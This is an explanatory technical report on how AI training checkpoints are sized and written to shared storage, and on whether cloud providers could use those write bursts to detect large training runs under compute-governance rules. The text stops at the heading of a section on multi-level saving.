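# Checkpoint writes as a storage-side sign of AI training runs

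## What is a checkpoint, and why would a cloud provider watch for one?

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run's state from which the run can resume. For example, a cluster of several thousand AI chips training a language model for six weeks might periodically write several terabytes of data to its shared storage within a few minutes. These bursts are almost the same size, and training continues between them. The company that operates the storage can measure their size and timing without opening any files, so they are a possible outside sign that somebody is training a large model.

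### What a run has to save

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called parameters, which together are the model's weights. Training adjusts them in small steps. In each step, the model predicts the next piece of text at many places in a batch of examples. The training software measures the error in these predictions and computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move each parameter to reduce the error. The software then moves every parameter slightly and starts on the next batch. After a few thousand steps, hardly any parameter has its original value.

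Most training algorithms use more than the latest gradient, because the gradient from a single batch is noisy. Adam, a very common choice, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to calculate how far to move the parameter. These averages are the optimizer state. A run that lost them could continue from the weights, but it would not train exactly as before, because the averages would have to build up again from zero.

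A full checkpoint holds the weights and the optimizer state. *Take a Break* (Mazzie, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the memory manufacturer Micron, also lists the state of the random-number generator and some descriptive data, and says the optimizer state is often the largest part. A full checkpoint takes up a dozen or more bytes per parameter, so a checkpoint of a model with a few hundred billion parameters fills several terabytes. A weights-only checkpoint is much smaller, and is enough to run or test the model but not to resume training exactly.

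The cluster's size matters less than one might expect because of how engineers divide the work. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters does not fit in the memory of one accelerator (the specialized chip, usually a GPU, that does the arithmetic), so they spread a single copy over a group of accelerators. One group would take far too long to get through the training data, so they set up many groups, each with its own complete copy of the model, and feed each group different examples. These copies are called data-parallel replicas. With 64 accelerators per copy, a cluster of 4,096 holds 64 replicas.

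At the end of each step, the replicas average their gradients and apply the same update, so they are all identical and the developer needs to save only one of the 64. If the developer doubles the number of replicas, training goes faster and the checkpoint stays the same size. Many processes usually write the checkpoint together, each saving its own piece, or shard, but the shards add up to one copy of the model and its optimizer state. An observer might therefore hope to estimate a model's size from the volume of the writes.

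The averaging also makes training fragile. If one server drops out, the others cannot complete the step, and thousands of working accelerators sit idle. Mazzie reports an average of 7.8 failures a day, or about one every three hours, on the 16,000-GPU cluster where Meta trained Llama 3. Extrapolating to 100,000 GPUs gives 50 to 60 a day.

If failures on Meta's cluster came at random at that rate, the chance of getting through a single day without one would be e to the power −7.8, or about 1 in 2,400. A run that had to start over after each failure would effectively never finish. With a checkpoint, the developer replaces the broken server, loads the last saved state into all the replicas, and loses only the work done since that save.

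Developers save checkpoints often so that they can recover a run, but they also use them for other purposes. They can pause training, use the machines for another project and resume the run later. They can return to an earlier state if training has gone wrong. They also test intermediate weights to check the model's progress, and start new training from old checkpoints, for instance to adapt a general model to a narrower task. The model they release is also a saved set of weights. Testing and release don't require optimizer state, so one run can produce both full checkpoints and smaller ones that contain only weights.

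### Where the copies go

Each training server, or node, has its own memory and solid-state drives, called node-local storage. Saving a checkpoint there is quick; Mazzie puts it at one to two seconds. But if the server fails, the developer can't reach the copy just when it is needed. Large runs therefore also save checkpoints to global storage, the shared file or object store that serves the whole cluster. This is slower, but the copy stays available if any one server fails. Many systems make frequent local copies for quick recovery and less frequent global ones for durability.

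Checkpointing produces far more writes than reads. In Mazzie's drive-level statistics, a checkpointing workload made about 341 million writes, 39.5 tebibytes in total, and 710 reads in just under eight hours. A run reads checkpoints mainly after a failure, so most of them are never loaded.

In the usual cloud arrangement, a provider operates the cluster and a tenant rents it to train a model. The tenant decides what runs on the servers, while the provider typically runs the network and often the global store as well. To plan capacity and find faults, the provider keeps telemetry on both, meaning routine measurements such as bytes written per second. A checkpoint appears in the storage telemetry if it reaches the provider's global store, but not if it stays on the training servers. The write is visible even if the tenant encrypts the checkpoint, because encryption hides the contents without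 changing the volume of data.

### Why an outsider would want to know

Some AI rules apply only above a fixed amount of training computation. The European Union's AI Act puts additional obligations on general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports from developers above its own threshold, and on computing clusters above a certain speed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that such schemes share the weakness of relying on self-reported figures. No regulator has an independent technical means of checking that a figure is right, or that the developer disclosed the run at all.

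*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers, which rent out the machines, act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, somewhat as banks do in the fight against money laundering. Providers would secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers are doing and, if necessary, cut off their access.

Two of the verification tasks concern the work itself. The first, compute accounting, is estimating how many operations a customer has used. In the simplest version, the provider multiplies the number of accelerators by their peak speed, the time in use, and the fraction of peak speed they reach. Ten thousand accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for 30 days at 40 percent of peak, perform about 10²⁵ operations, which is the European threshold.

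But that total could belong to one large training run, twenty small ones, or a month of answering questions from the public. Accounting alone gives an upper limit on any single run. To learn more, the provider needs workload classification, which means determining what kind of work the machines were doing. A reliable sign of training would help with this.

Heim and colleagues think classification is feasible for very large runs. They expect frontier training to occupy tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant load, with regular communication between servers and little internet traffic. They sketch a procedure in which customers declare what they are doing, the provider checks the declaration with an automatic classifier, and staff follow up doubtful cases. They cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy across ten model architectures. They rightly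 caution against relying on that figure, because the researchers who tested the classifiers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and because even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a false alarm means a report to a regulator.

The paper's appendix lists ten attributes in a table that a provider might observe. They include the hardware a customer requests, the hours of use, power draw, network traffic between and within servers, how busy the accelerators and their memory are, and counts of operations by numerical precision. The last entries are things a provider cannot ordinarily see, such as the training data. The table does not include writes to storage. The main text discusses metering data into and out of the cluster, but only to find out whether machines elsewhere took part in the work.

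One entry in the table, the modification of weights, comes close. Heim and colleagues list it as a telling attribute because training has to change the weights in memory, while a model that only answers questions leaves them alone. They also rate it as impossible to observe at present. A checkpoint is indirect evidence that the weights are changing, since there is little reason to save several terabytes of model state repeatedly unless the state keeps changing. The provider can only presume this, because it sees only that a large volume of data arrived, but it can see that much with equipment it already has.

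The gap in the table matters most for "bare-metal" rentals, where the tenant controls all the software on the server. Heim and colleagues note that data on accelerator activity is hard to collect there, although the provider still controls the network. The provider can also measure traffic to any storage it runs, and researchers have identified training runs from a production cluster's storage records. The argument is weaker where the AI developer owns its data center. The provider and tenant are then the same company, so the provider has good reason to help hide a run, and the storage records are useful only if an inspector can obtain and trust them.

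Other work on monitoring has mostly focused on signals other than storage. Ansari lists hardware configuration, chip-hours, network layout, power and bandwidth among the records that providers already hold, but again not storage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how one government could check that another's data centers are not being used for a large training run. Its main proposals include partly re-running declared work in a data center that both sides trust, restricting the bandwidth between groups of chips, and attaching a secure processor that can save snapshots of a chip's memory. Re-running a stretch of training requires a saved state to start from, so such a scheme would use checkpoints as evidence to open and examine. Monitoring only the traffic that checkpoints cause is a separate idea and much less intrusive.

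Power use has been studied more than storage writes as a sign of training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, track the repeating pattern that training steps produce in a facility's electricity use. In simulations where the operator made no attempt to hide the training, their method caught at least 96 percent of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) applies a classifier to measurements that software can read from each server, and points out that many proposals for regulating compute implicitly depend on someone being able to identify training reliably. Storage writes would add another signal, and they might indicate the size of the model, which power does not.

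As of December 2026, the main US federal duties in force for providers come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Since November 19, it has required due diligence on customers and a license for advanced chips in overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Duties to report training have lapsed or never took effect. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and the Commerce Department has proposed two reporting rules but has finalized neither. The first, proposed in January 2024, would require cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models; AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as not enacted. The second, described in Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting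 Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), would require quarterly reports on runs above 10²⁶ operations.

In December, Microsoft was still asking for a general requirement that cloud vendors screen customers who develop AI and report questionable behavior, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). But the November rule gives some data centers a practical reason to classify workloads. It applies above a computing power threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts to show a user, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know whether its customer is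 running a recommender or training something else.

No law requires a cloud provider to watch for checkpoints. Whether watching is worthwhile depends on what the provider can learn about a training run from the writes and whether a tenant can hide them.

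## How large is a checkpoint for a given model?

A full checkpoint usually takes up about 14 bytes per model parameter. At that rate, a checkpoint of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405.8 billion parameters, would take up about 5.7 terabytes, seven times as much as its 16-bit weights alone. The 14 bytes are the total size of the numbers that training keeps for each parameter, so the checkpoint is smaller if the developer keeps fewer of them or stores them less precisely.

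### Adding up the bytes

Training software usually stores each number in either 32 bits (4 bytes) or 16 bits (2 bytes). 32-bit numbers are more precise, but 16-bit numbers take half the memory, and accelerators calculate with them much faster. Most large runs use both formats, a method called mixed-precision training. The accelerators do most of the arithmetic with a 16-bit copy of the weights, while the optimizer keeps a 32-bit copy, called the master weights.

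Training needs the second copy, the 32-bit master weights, because each step changes the weights so little. In bfloat16 (BF16), a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If a step adds 0.0001 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1. A thousand such steps should move the weight to 1.1, but in BF16 they would leave it at 1. In 32 bits the next number above 1 is about 1.0000001, so the small changes accumulate. After each step, the software rounds the master weights to 16 bits for the accelerators to use in the next step.

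Adam's two running averages usually take 32 bits each as well. For every parameter, then, a full checkpoint contains:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight
- 4 bytes for the master weight
- 4 bytes for the average of recent gradients
- 4 bytes for the average of their squares

A checkpoint takes up 14 bytes per parameter. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives 2 bytes for weights and 12 for optimizer data. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives an equivalent minimum of seven times the size of the 16-bit model. The step count, random-number state and settings add almost nothing.

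Some checkpoints need only 12 bytes per parameter. The 16-bit weights are the master weights after rounding, so the software can leave them out and recreate them when it loads the checkpoint. A checkpoint from a run done entirely in 32 bits also takes 12 bytes per parameter, with 4 for the weights and 4 for each of the two averages. *GoCkpt* (2025) describes 32-bit training as the conventional method that mixed precision replaced.

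People who plan storage sometimes use a looser figure of 16 bytes per parameter, which is an estimate of accelerator memory. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks it down into the same 14 bytes plus 2 for a 16-bit gradient. An accelerator has to hold the gradient during a step, but a checkpoint doesn't need it, because the optimizer has already used it by the end of the step and the next batch will produce a new one. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 12, 14 and 16 bytes per parameter give 840 GB, 980 GB and 1.12 TB.

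### Why a bigger cluster doesn't mean a bigger checkpoint

For a given model, checkpoint size does not depend on the number of accelerators, since the developer saves only one data-parallel replica. It does not depend on the amount of training data either. Kartik and Tartow (2024), in *A Checkpoint on Checkpoints in LLMs*, use the example of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers. One copy of the model occupies eight servers, so the cluster holds 16 copies, and only eight servers need to save anything. Kartik and Tartow say people often wrongly assume that every GPU needs checkpointing.

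Their second example is a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, with six replicas of 512 GPUs each. Its checkpoint was 13.8 TB, or about 14 bytes per parameter. If each GPU had 80 GB of memory, the cluster had about 246 TB, and the checkpoint was less than 6 percent of that. In *Storage Requirements for AI*, Cardente also warns against sizing storage as though a checkpoint had to capture all of the GPUs' memory.

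Many runs divide the optimizer state among the replicas so that no accelerator has to hold all of it. With *d* replicas, each keeps 12/*d* bytes per parameter of master weights and running averages. All the replicas then write part of the checkpoint, but their shares still add up to 12 bytes per parameter, and one replica also writes the 2 bytes of 16-bit weights.

*Beyond Throughput* (Zheng, 2025) reports tests at Argonne National Laboratory in which the size of a checkpoint hardly changed as the number of GPUs quadrupled. The tests saved a model of about a trillion parameters on 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 GPUs. The time to save the optimizer state fell from 5.9 seconds to 2.9 and then 1.4, as more processes shared the work. Multiplying the total time by the bandwidth gives volumes of about 15.0, 14.7 and 14.2 TB.

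More training data lengthens the run, which usually means more checkpoints of the same size. A larger cluster may also save more often because it fails more often. A day's total writes reflect both effects, so an observer has to separate the individual checkpoints before this calculation is useful.

### Checking the figure against a benchmark

MLPerf Storage, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how quickly storage systems handle AI work and has included checkpointing since version 2.0 in 2025. The software fills memory with data arranged like a model and its optimizer state, then saves that data. Three of its four models imitate the Llama 3 family, and the fourth, called "1T", extrapolates to a larger size. Wilson and De Salvador, in *The MLPerf Storage Benchmark and Lustre*, list the four checkpoint sizes as 105 GB, 912 GB, 5.29 TB and 18 TB.

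They also list the models' dimensions, from which one can count the parameters. For a model built like Llama 3, the count *P* is very nearly

*P* = *L* × (2*h*² + 2*hk* + 3*hf*) + 2*Vh*

Here *L* is the number of layers and *h* is the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token (piece of text) as it passes through. The first two terms in the brackets cover the matrices for attention, the mechanism that lets the model relate one token to others. Attention's "keys" and "values" have width *k*, and several parts of the mechanism can share them to save memory. The term 3*hf* covers the three matrices of the feed-forward block, which has width *f*. The last term covers two tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, for a vocabulary of *V* tokens. *Running LLM Checkpointing Benchmark using DLIO* (Zheng, 2025) gives the vocabulary as 128,000.

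For the "1T" model, *L* is 128, *h* is 25,872 and *f* is 98,304. It has 192 attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) that share 32 sets of keys and values, so *k* is 25,872 × 32/192, or 4,312. Each layer has about 9.19 billion parameters, and the whole model has 1.18 trillion.

| Model | Parameters, from the dimensions | At 14 bytes each | The same in GiB | Listed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
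| 8B | 8.03 billion | 112 GB | 105 | 105 GB |
| 70B | 69.9 billion | 978 GB | 911 | 912 GB |
| 405B | 405.8 billion | 5.68 TB | 5,292 | 5.29 TB |
| "1T" | 1.18 trillion | 16.6 TB | 15,427 | 18 TB |

The first three sizes match almost exactly if the listed gigabytes are binary. A gigabyte (GB) is 10⁹ bytes, while a gibibyte (GiB) is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7 percent more, and a lot of software writes "GB" for both. In the logs in *MLPerf Storage*, a set of instructions from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the 8B checkpoint takes 19.63 seconds at 5.34 GiB per second, which comes to 105 GiB, so the listed gigabytes are binary. The "5.29 TB" is 5,290 GiB divided by 1,000, so it is neither a decimal nor a binary terabyte. Reading the 105 GB as decimal would give 13.1 bytes per parameter, which is too low.

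The files contain the expected parts. According to *MLPerf Storage*, a page of technical notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, each of eight processes writes one file with about 1.9 GB of weights for the 8B model and another with three 3.75 GB blocks, one for the master weights and one for each of the two averages. These sizes are in the ratio 2 : 4 : 4 : 4.

However, the match confirms only the arithmetic and the units, not what developers actually save, because the benchmark's designers chose those four terms. The notes on Lockwood's site harshly criticize the benchmark's realism and describe its way of saving as the most primitive available.

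The 18 TB figure is too high in either unit. MLCommons gives 15 TB in its explanation of the benchmark, of which 13.2 TB is optimizer state. The optimizer figure is consistent with 12 bytes for each of 1.18 trillion parameters, which comes to 13,200 GiB. Results from version 3.0 also support the lower total. According to StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0*, the fastest system wrote the largest checkpoint at 877.52 GiB per second for 17.74 seconds, or about 15,570 GiB, which is within 1 percent of the calculated size.

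The higher number is probably left over from an early version of the test. Zheng's instructions from February 2025 list 17 TB for the "1T" model and 1.1 TB for the 70B. Both figures fit the formula if every attention head has its own keys and values (*k* = *h*), which gives 17,300 GiB for the larger model and 1,042 GiB for the smaller. A sample log in the same instructions also shows a checkpoint of 1,042.8 "GB". In the current dimensions, heads share keys and values, which makes the largest checkpoint about 11 percent smaller.

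The name "1T" can also mislead, because it understates the parameter count. Dividing 16.6 TB by one trillion gives 16.6 bytes per parameter, which might wrongly suggest that the checkpoint included gradients. The version 3.0 results call the same category 1.25T, which is closer but about 6 percent too high.

In an article about compressing checkpoints, NVIDIA gives a different size for a 70-billion-parameter model, 782 "GB". It says these are really GiB, so the decimal size is 840 GB, or 12 bytes per parameter. This total is made up differently from the 12 bytes above. NVIDIA counts 2 bytes for the weights, 8 for the two averages and 2 for the gradients, and leaves out the master weights. A mixed-precision run that resumed from such a checkpoint would have to start from rounded weights, so it would not continue exactly as before. A run that keeps its only copy of the weights in 16 bits would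 have no master weights to save, but it wouldn't need to save gradients either, so 10 bytes per parameter would be enough.

### What changes the number of bytes

Most of a checkpoint is optimizer state, so developers can save the most space there. NVIDIA describes 16-bit weights with 32-bit averages as standard for most large-scale training. The averages can be stored in fewer bits, despite NVIDIA's claim that the optimizer state stays in 32 bits whatever the precision of the weights. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's own training software, explains how to store Adam's averages in 16 or even 8 bits and convert them to 32 bits only for the calculation. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, trained with BF16 averages. This reduces each average from 4 bytes to 2, and the full checkpoint comes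 to 10 bytes per parameter.

Optimizers that store their averages in 8 bits shrink the checkpoint further. *Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) puts the two averages in 8-bit AdamW, a common variant of Adam, at 2 bytes per parameter in total. Adding both copies of the weights brings the checkpoint to 8 bytes per parameter.

*FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also shrinks the master weights. It keeps a 16-bit weight and a small correction, from which the software can rebuild a more precise value. Together with 8-bit averages, this reduces training memory from 16 bytes per parameter to 7. Two of those bytes hold the gradient, which isn't saved, so the checkpoint needs about 5 bytes per parameter. The paper reports checkpoints less than half the usual size.

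Another approach is to keep fewer averages. Muon, an optimizer that Moonshot AI adapted to train its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 in 2025, keeps one running average where Adam keeps two. In 32 bits this saves 4 bytes per parameter, although developers usually still train a small share of the parameters, such as the token tables, with Adam. New optimizers can also store more values. *M+Adam* (2026) proposes one that stores three per parameter, but it keeps all three in 16 bits and has no 32-bit master weights, so its total is only 8 bytes per parameter.

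Saving or training only part of the state shrinks a checkpoint the most. A weights-only checkpoint in 16 bits needs 2 bytes per parameter, a seventh of the full size.

Adapters are small sets of extra parameters that a developer trains while keeping the original model's weights frozen. In the best-known kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), two thin matrices represent the change to a large one. An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67 million entries, while two thin matrices 16 numbers wide have 262,000 in total. The developer doesn't have to save the frozen weights again because they don't change. If an adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model has 0.3 percent as many parameters as the model, the adapter's full checkpoint is about 3 GB.

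| What the run saves | Bytes per parameter | Size for 70 billion parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-precision Adam, everything | 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 | 980 GB | Han and colleagues |
| 32-bit weights and averages only | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 840 GB | 32-bit training, in *GoCkpt* |
| Adam with 16-bit averages | 2 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10 | 700 GB | DeepSeek-V3 |
| One 32-bit average | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 700 GB | Muon |
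| Adam with 8-bit averages | 2 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 8 | 560 GB | 8-bit AdamW |
| 16-bit weights and three 16-bit optimizer values | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 560 GB | *M+Adam* |
| 8-bit averages and compact master weights | about 5 | 350 GB | Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues |
| 16-bit weights only | 2 | 140 GB | a released model |
| Adapter with 0.3 percent as many parameters | 14 × 0.003 = 0.04 | 3 GB | LoRA |

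Full checkpoints of the same model can therefore differ in size by a factor of nearly three, even before compression. Some quite different methods also produce the same total, so an observer who sees only the volume can't tell which of them the developer used.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

Llama 3 is a dense model, meaning it uses nearly all of its parameters for every token. Many of the largest recent models are instead mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion, its active parameters, for any one token.

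A checkpoint has to include every expert. Different tokens go to different experts, so over a batch of millions of tokens practically every expert processes some and is updated. Each expert also has its own master weights and running averages. An expert that received no tokens in the latest step may still be needed in the next, so the run couldn't resume without it.

NVIDIA bases its checkpoint estimates for mixture-of-experts models on the total parameter count. For DeepSeek-V3 it gives 7,490 GiB, or about 8 TB, which is 12 bytes for each of the 671 billion parameters. Counting only the active parameters would give about 440 GB, which is too small by a factor of 18. If the averages are stored in BF16, as in the Megatron Core example, 10 bytes per parameter is a better figure, and the checkpoint is 6.7 TB.

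Training computation, on the other hand, depends mainly on the active parameters. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have a checkpoint as large as DeepSeek-V3's if saved in the same way, but it would need roughly 18 times as much computation for each token of training data. Two runs with equally large checkpoints could therefore fall on opposite sides of a legal threshold such as the European Union's 10²⁵ operations, even if they trained on the same text.

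## How does a checkpoint travel from the accelerators to shared storage?

A checkpoint usually travels in two stages. Each server copies its shards from accelerator memory into its own main memory, then sends them over the network to global storage. The first stage is much faster. On Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, each of a server's four GPUs can copy 25 GB per second into main memory, for a total of 100 GB per second. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same server can write only about 10 GB per second to files. All 560 servers share a file system that accepts at most 650 GB per second, which leaves about 1.2 GB per second for each if they all write at once.

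The weights must not change while the accelerators copy them, or the checkpoint would mix values from two training steps. Checkpointing systems differ mainly in how long they pause training. In a synchronous design, training stops until the whole checkpoint is in shared storage. In an asynchronous design, it stops only for all or part of the copy into main memory. A multi-level design saves checkpoints often to node-local storage and copies only some of them to shared storage.

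### Synchronous saving

DeepSpeed, a widely used training library from Microsoft, saves checkpoints synchronously by default. After the optimizer has updated the weights, every process stops training, copies its shard into main memory, serializes it (converts it into a form that can be written to a file), and writes the file. Training resumes when the slowest process has finished.

Maurya and colleagues timed one process as it saved a checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. It spent 3.9 seconds on serialization, 1.9 on copying the data into main memory and 16.1 on writing, about 22 seconds in total. DeepSpeed uses PyTorch's standard save function, which wrote at about 1 GB per second in their tests, a tenth of the speed the server could reach.

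A synchronous checkpoint appears at global storage as one burst of writes that starts a few seconds after training stops and ends at about the time training resumes. The whole cluster is idle until then, so the developer has a strong reason to make the burst as short as the equipment allows, which means a higher write rate.

If a server fails during the burst, the checkpoint is useless, even if nearly all of it has arrived. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that the processes write separate files, and one missing file can spoil the whole set. The processes therefore have to confirm to each other that they have all finished. With about 10,000 GPUs, the standard method of confirming this held up training for about 20 seconds per checkpoint.

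A failed save can also destroy the previous checkpoint. Mohan, Phanishayee and Chidambaram (2021) found in *CheckFreq* that some of PyTorch's official training scripts wrote each checkpoint over the last one to save space. A crash during the write could leave the run with no usable copy and force it to restart from the beginning. A run can avoid this by writing each checkpoint to a new file and deleting the old one only when the new one is complete. A failed save would then look like a write burst that stops early, followed by reads as the run loads the previous checkpoint.

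### Asynchronous saving

CheckFreq, an early asynchronous system from the University of Texas and Microsoft Research, divides a save into a "snapshot" and a "persist" phase. The snapshot copies the training state into memory, and the persist phase writes that copy to a drive while training continues.

CheckFreq also takes most of the snapshot while training continues. The weights and optimizer state change only in the short update at the end of each training step, so CheckFreq can copy them during the next step's forward pass (which computes the predictions) and backward pass (which computes the gradients). If the copy isn't finished when the next update is due, the update waits.

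Mohan and colleagues measured each improvement separately on VGG16, an image-recognition network with a checkpoint of about 1 GB. On a server with V100 GPUs and a solid-state drive, a synchronous save paused training for 3.6 seconds. Writing in the background reduced the pause to 1.5 seconds, and copying in the background as well reduced it to 0.3 seconds. On a server with older GPUs and a hard disk, the pause fell from 10.7 seconds to 1.3 seconds and then to 0.07 seconds.

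CheckFreq allows only one unfinished checkpoint at a time. If the next one is due before the previous write finishes, training waits. Abandoning the previous write would be risky, because the run could then lose both checkpoints in a crash. To avoid such waits, CheckFreq times the training steps and the writes at the start of a run and chooses a checkpoint interval long enough to keep the slowdown below a limit the user sets.

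In one test with a 5 percent limit on slowdown, CheckFreq saved a checkpoint every 14 steps. When a second job began writing to the same drive, keeping that interval would have raised the slowdown to 35 percent, so CheckFreq lengthened it to 19 steps. The interval between a run's bursts of checkpoint writes can therefore depend on how busy the storage is.

VGG16 fits on a single GPU, but *DataStates-LLM* applies the same idea to language models whose state is spread over many GPUs. Maurya, Underwood and colleagues (2024) call the method "lazy" copying. Their software reserves a block of main memory at the start of the run and reuses it for every checkpoint, because setting aside new memory each time is slow. It starts sending data to the shared file system as soon as the first pieces reach main memory, so the write burst can begin before the copy from the GPUs is complete.

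The 2026 version also avoids most of the serialization. Nearly all of a checkpoint is large arrays of numbers that can go straight into a file, but the standard save function converts them anyway. DataStates-LLM converts only the rest, which cut serialization from 3.9 seconds to 0.016 in the 7-billion-parameter test.

The copy into main memory took 0.6 seconds, which is close to the hardware limit. The checkpoint had about 95 GB of arrays, or 12 GB per GPU, which takes about 0.5 seconds to copy at 25 GB per second. Writing to files took 3.8 seconds instead of 16.1, so the burst was about four times as high as with DeepSpeed's default method. An asynchronous save makes slow writes practical, but it can still write quickly and put a heavy load on storage.

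Developers may also save more often if checkpoints delay training less. Maurya and colleagues trained the same model for 50 steps with DataStates-LLM, saving every second step, and finished in 195 seconds. With TorchSnapshot, an asynchronous system from the PyTorch team, the 50 steps took 208 seconds while saving only every tenth step. The first run would have written about 2.4 TB and the second about 0.5 TB. When saving every second step, the write bursts would merge into an almost continuous stream.

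An asynchronous run can get ahead of the storage only until the main memory set aside for checkpoints is full. The next checkpoint then has to wait for the drain to free some of that memory, so a run that saves too often slows down to the speed of the storage. In the 2026 tests, DataStates-LLM had 80 GB of main memory per server for checkpoints, and each server's shards took up 40 to 60 GB, so there was room for about one complete checkpoint.

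An asynchronous save can still fail midway. If a server dies before its shards reach global storage, the copy in its memory is lost, and the run has to return to the last complete checkpoint. DataStates-LLM checks for completeness in the background with a two-phase commit. Each process reports that its files are safe, and the software marks the checkpoint as valid only after all of them have reported.

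### Asynchronous saving in production

The largest measured saves come from ByteDance. Its ByteCheckpoint system builds on Distributed Checkpoint (DCP), the checkpointing library of PyTorch, the most widely used open-source training framework. According to PyTorch, each process using DCP saves its own part of the model without first exchanging data with the others. The files record where each part belongs, so a run can later load them on a different number of GPUs.

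PyTorch's Distributed Checkpoint (DCP) made large saves practical. An IBM researcher quoted by PyTorch recalls that an 11-billion-parameter checkpoint once took almost half an hour to write. With DCP, a 30-billion-parameter model took just over three minutes, including the optimizer state. DCP's asynchronous mode then let training continue during the write to storage. According to PyTorch's *Asynchronous Saving with Distributed Checkpoint (DCP)*, this mode first copies the state into main memory, which requires enough extra memory to hold each process's share.

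ByteCheckpoint shortens the pause further, partly by planning the save only once. The processes have to agree on which of them writes what, and this took 62 seconds for a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs. The plan stays the same until the run restarts, so ByteCheckpoint reuses it for later checkpoints. It also moves the final check for completeness into the background.

| System | Model | Accelerators | Pause before | Pause after |
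|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckFreq | VGG16 | V100 server | 3.6 s | 0.3 s |
| DCP, asynchronous mode | 7 billion parameters | not stated | 148.8 s | 6.3 s |
| DataStates-LLM (2026) | 7 billion | 8 A100s | about 22 s | 0.02 to 0.6 s |
| ByteCheckpoint | 4 billion (video) | 128 A100s | 61.4 s | 0.38 s |
| ByteCheckpoint | 70 billion | 2,400 H800s | 4.7 s | 0.39 s |
| ByteCheckpoint | 70 billion | 4,800 H800s | 4.7 s | 0.36 s |
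| ByteCheckpoint | 405 billion | 8,960 H800s | not stated | 0.59 s |

The figures in the "before" column are not all comparable. Wan and colleagues compared ByteCheckpoint with systems that already saved asynchronously, while the DCP figures, which PyTorch published with IBM, use a synchronous save as the baseline. The range for DataStates-LLM depends on how much of the 0.6-second copy overlaps with the forward and backward passes. The pause still fell below a second in most of these tests, including the one with the largest model, so training barely slows down while the cluster writes several terabytes.

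The time to finish the save matters more to an observer at global storage, and for the 405-billion-parameter model it was 51 seconds. At 14 bytes per parameter, the checkpoint was about 5.7 TB, so the average rate was about 110 GB per second. ByteDance's storage system can handle 10 TB per second, so the save used about 1 percent of its bandwidth. An earlier ByteDance system took 200 seconds to save a 175-billion-parameter model from 4,096 GPUs, which works out at about 12 GB per second.

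The height of a burst also depends on how many servers write the checkpoint. Older systems have a single data-parallel replica write all the weights. ByteCheckpoint divides them among the replicas by giving each shard to whichever process has the least to write so far. It saved the 70-billion-parameter model in 13.1 seconds on 2,400 GPUs and in 8.6 seconds on 4,800. A bigger cluster therefore writes the same volume in a shorter, higher burst.

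Software changes alone can alter how long a save takes on the same machines. *6x faster Async Checkpointing in PyTorch, using Cached Plans, no GIL contention* (Wright, Vadakkanchery and colleagues, 2025) describes training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 1,856 GPUs, where improvements to DCP cut the background part of each save from about 436 seconds to 67. Some of that time goes to coordination between processes, so the burst itself may have shortened less than sixfold. A provider that recognized a tenant's bursts by their length could still fail to recognize them after such an update.

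Bursts can also have a long tail in which little data arrives, so the end of a save doesn't reliably show when the main burst ended. Besides the model and optimizer, ByteCheckpoint saves the state of the data loader, the software that feeds examples to the accelerators. This state is usually small, but in video training it can include a buffer of up to 20 GB. Only some processes hold it, and they finish last. With this state included, the 4,800-GPU save took 25 seconds instead of 8.6. For a 7-billion-parameter vision model, uploading the data loader's many small files one after another took 73 percent of the saving time before ByteDance changed the software to upload them in parallel.

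### Multi-level saving

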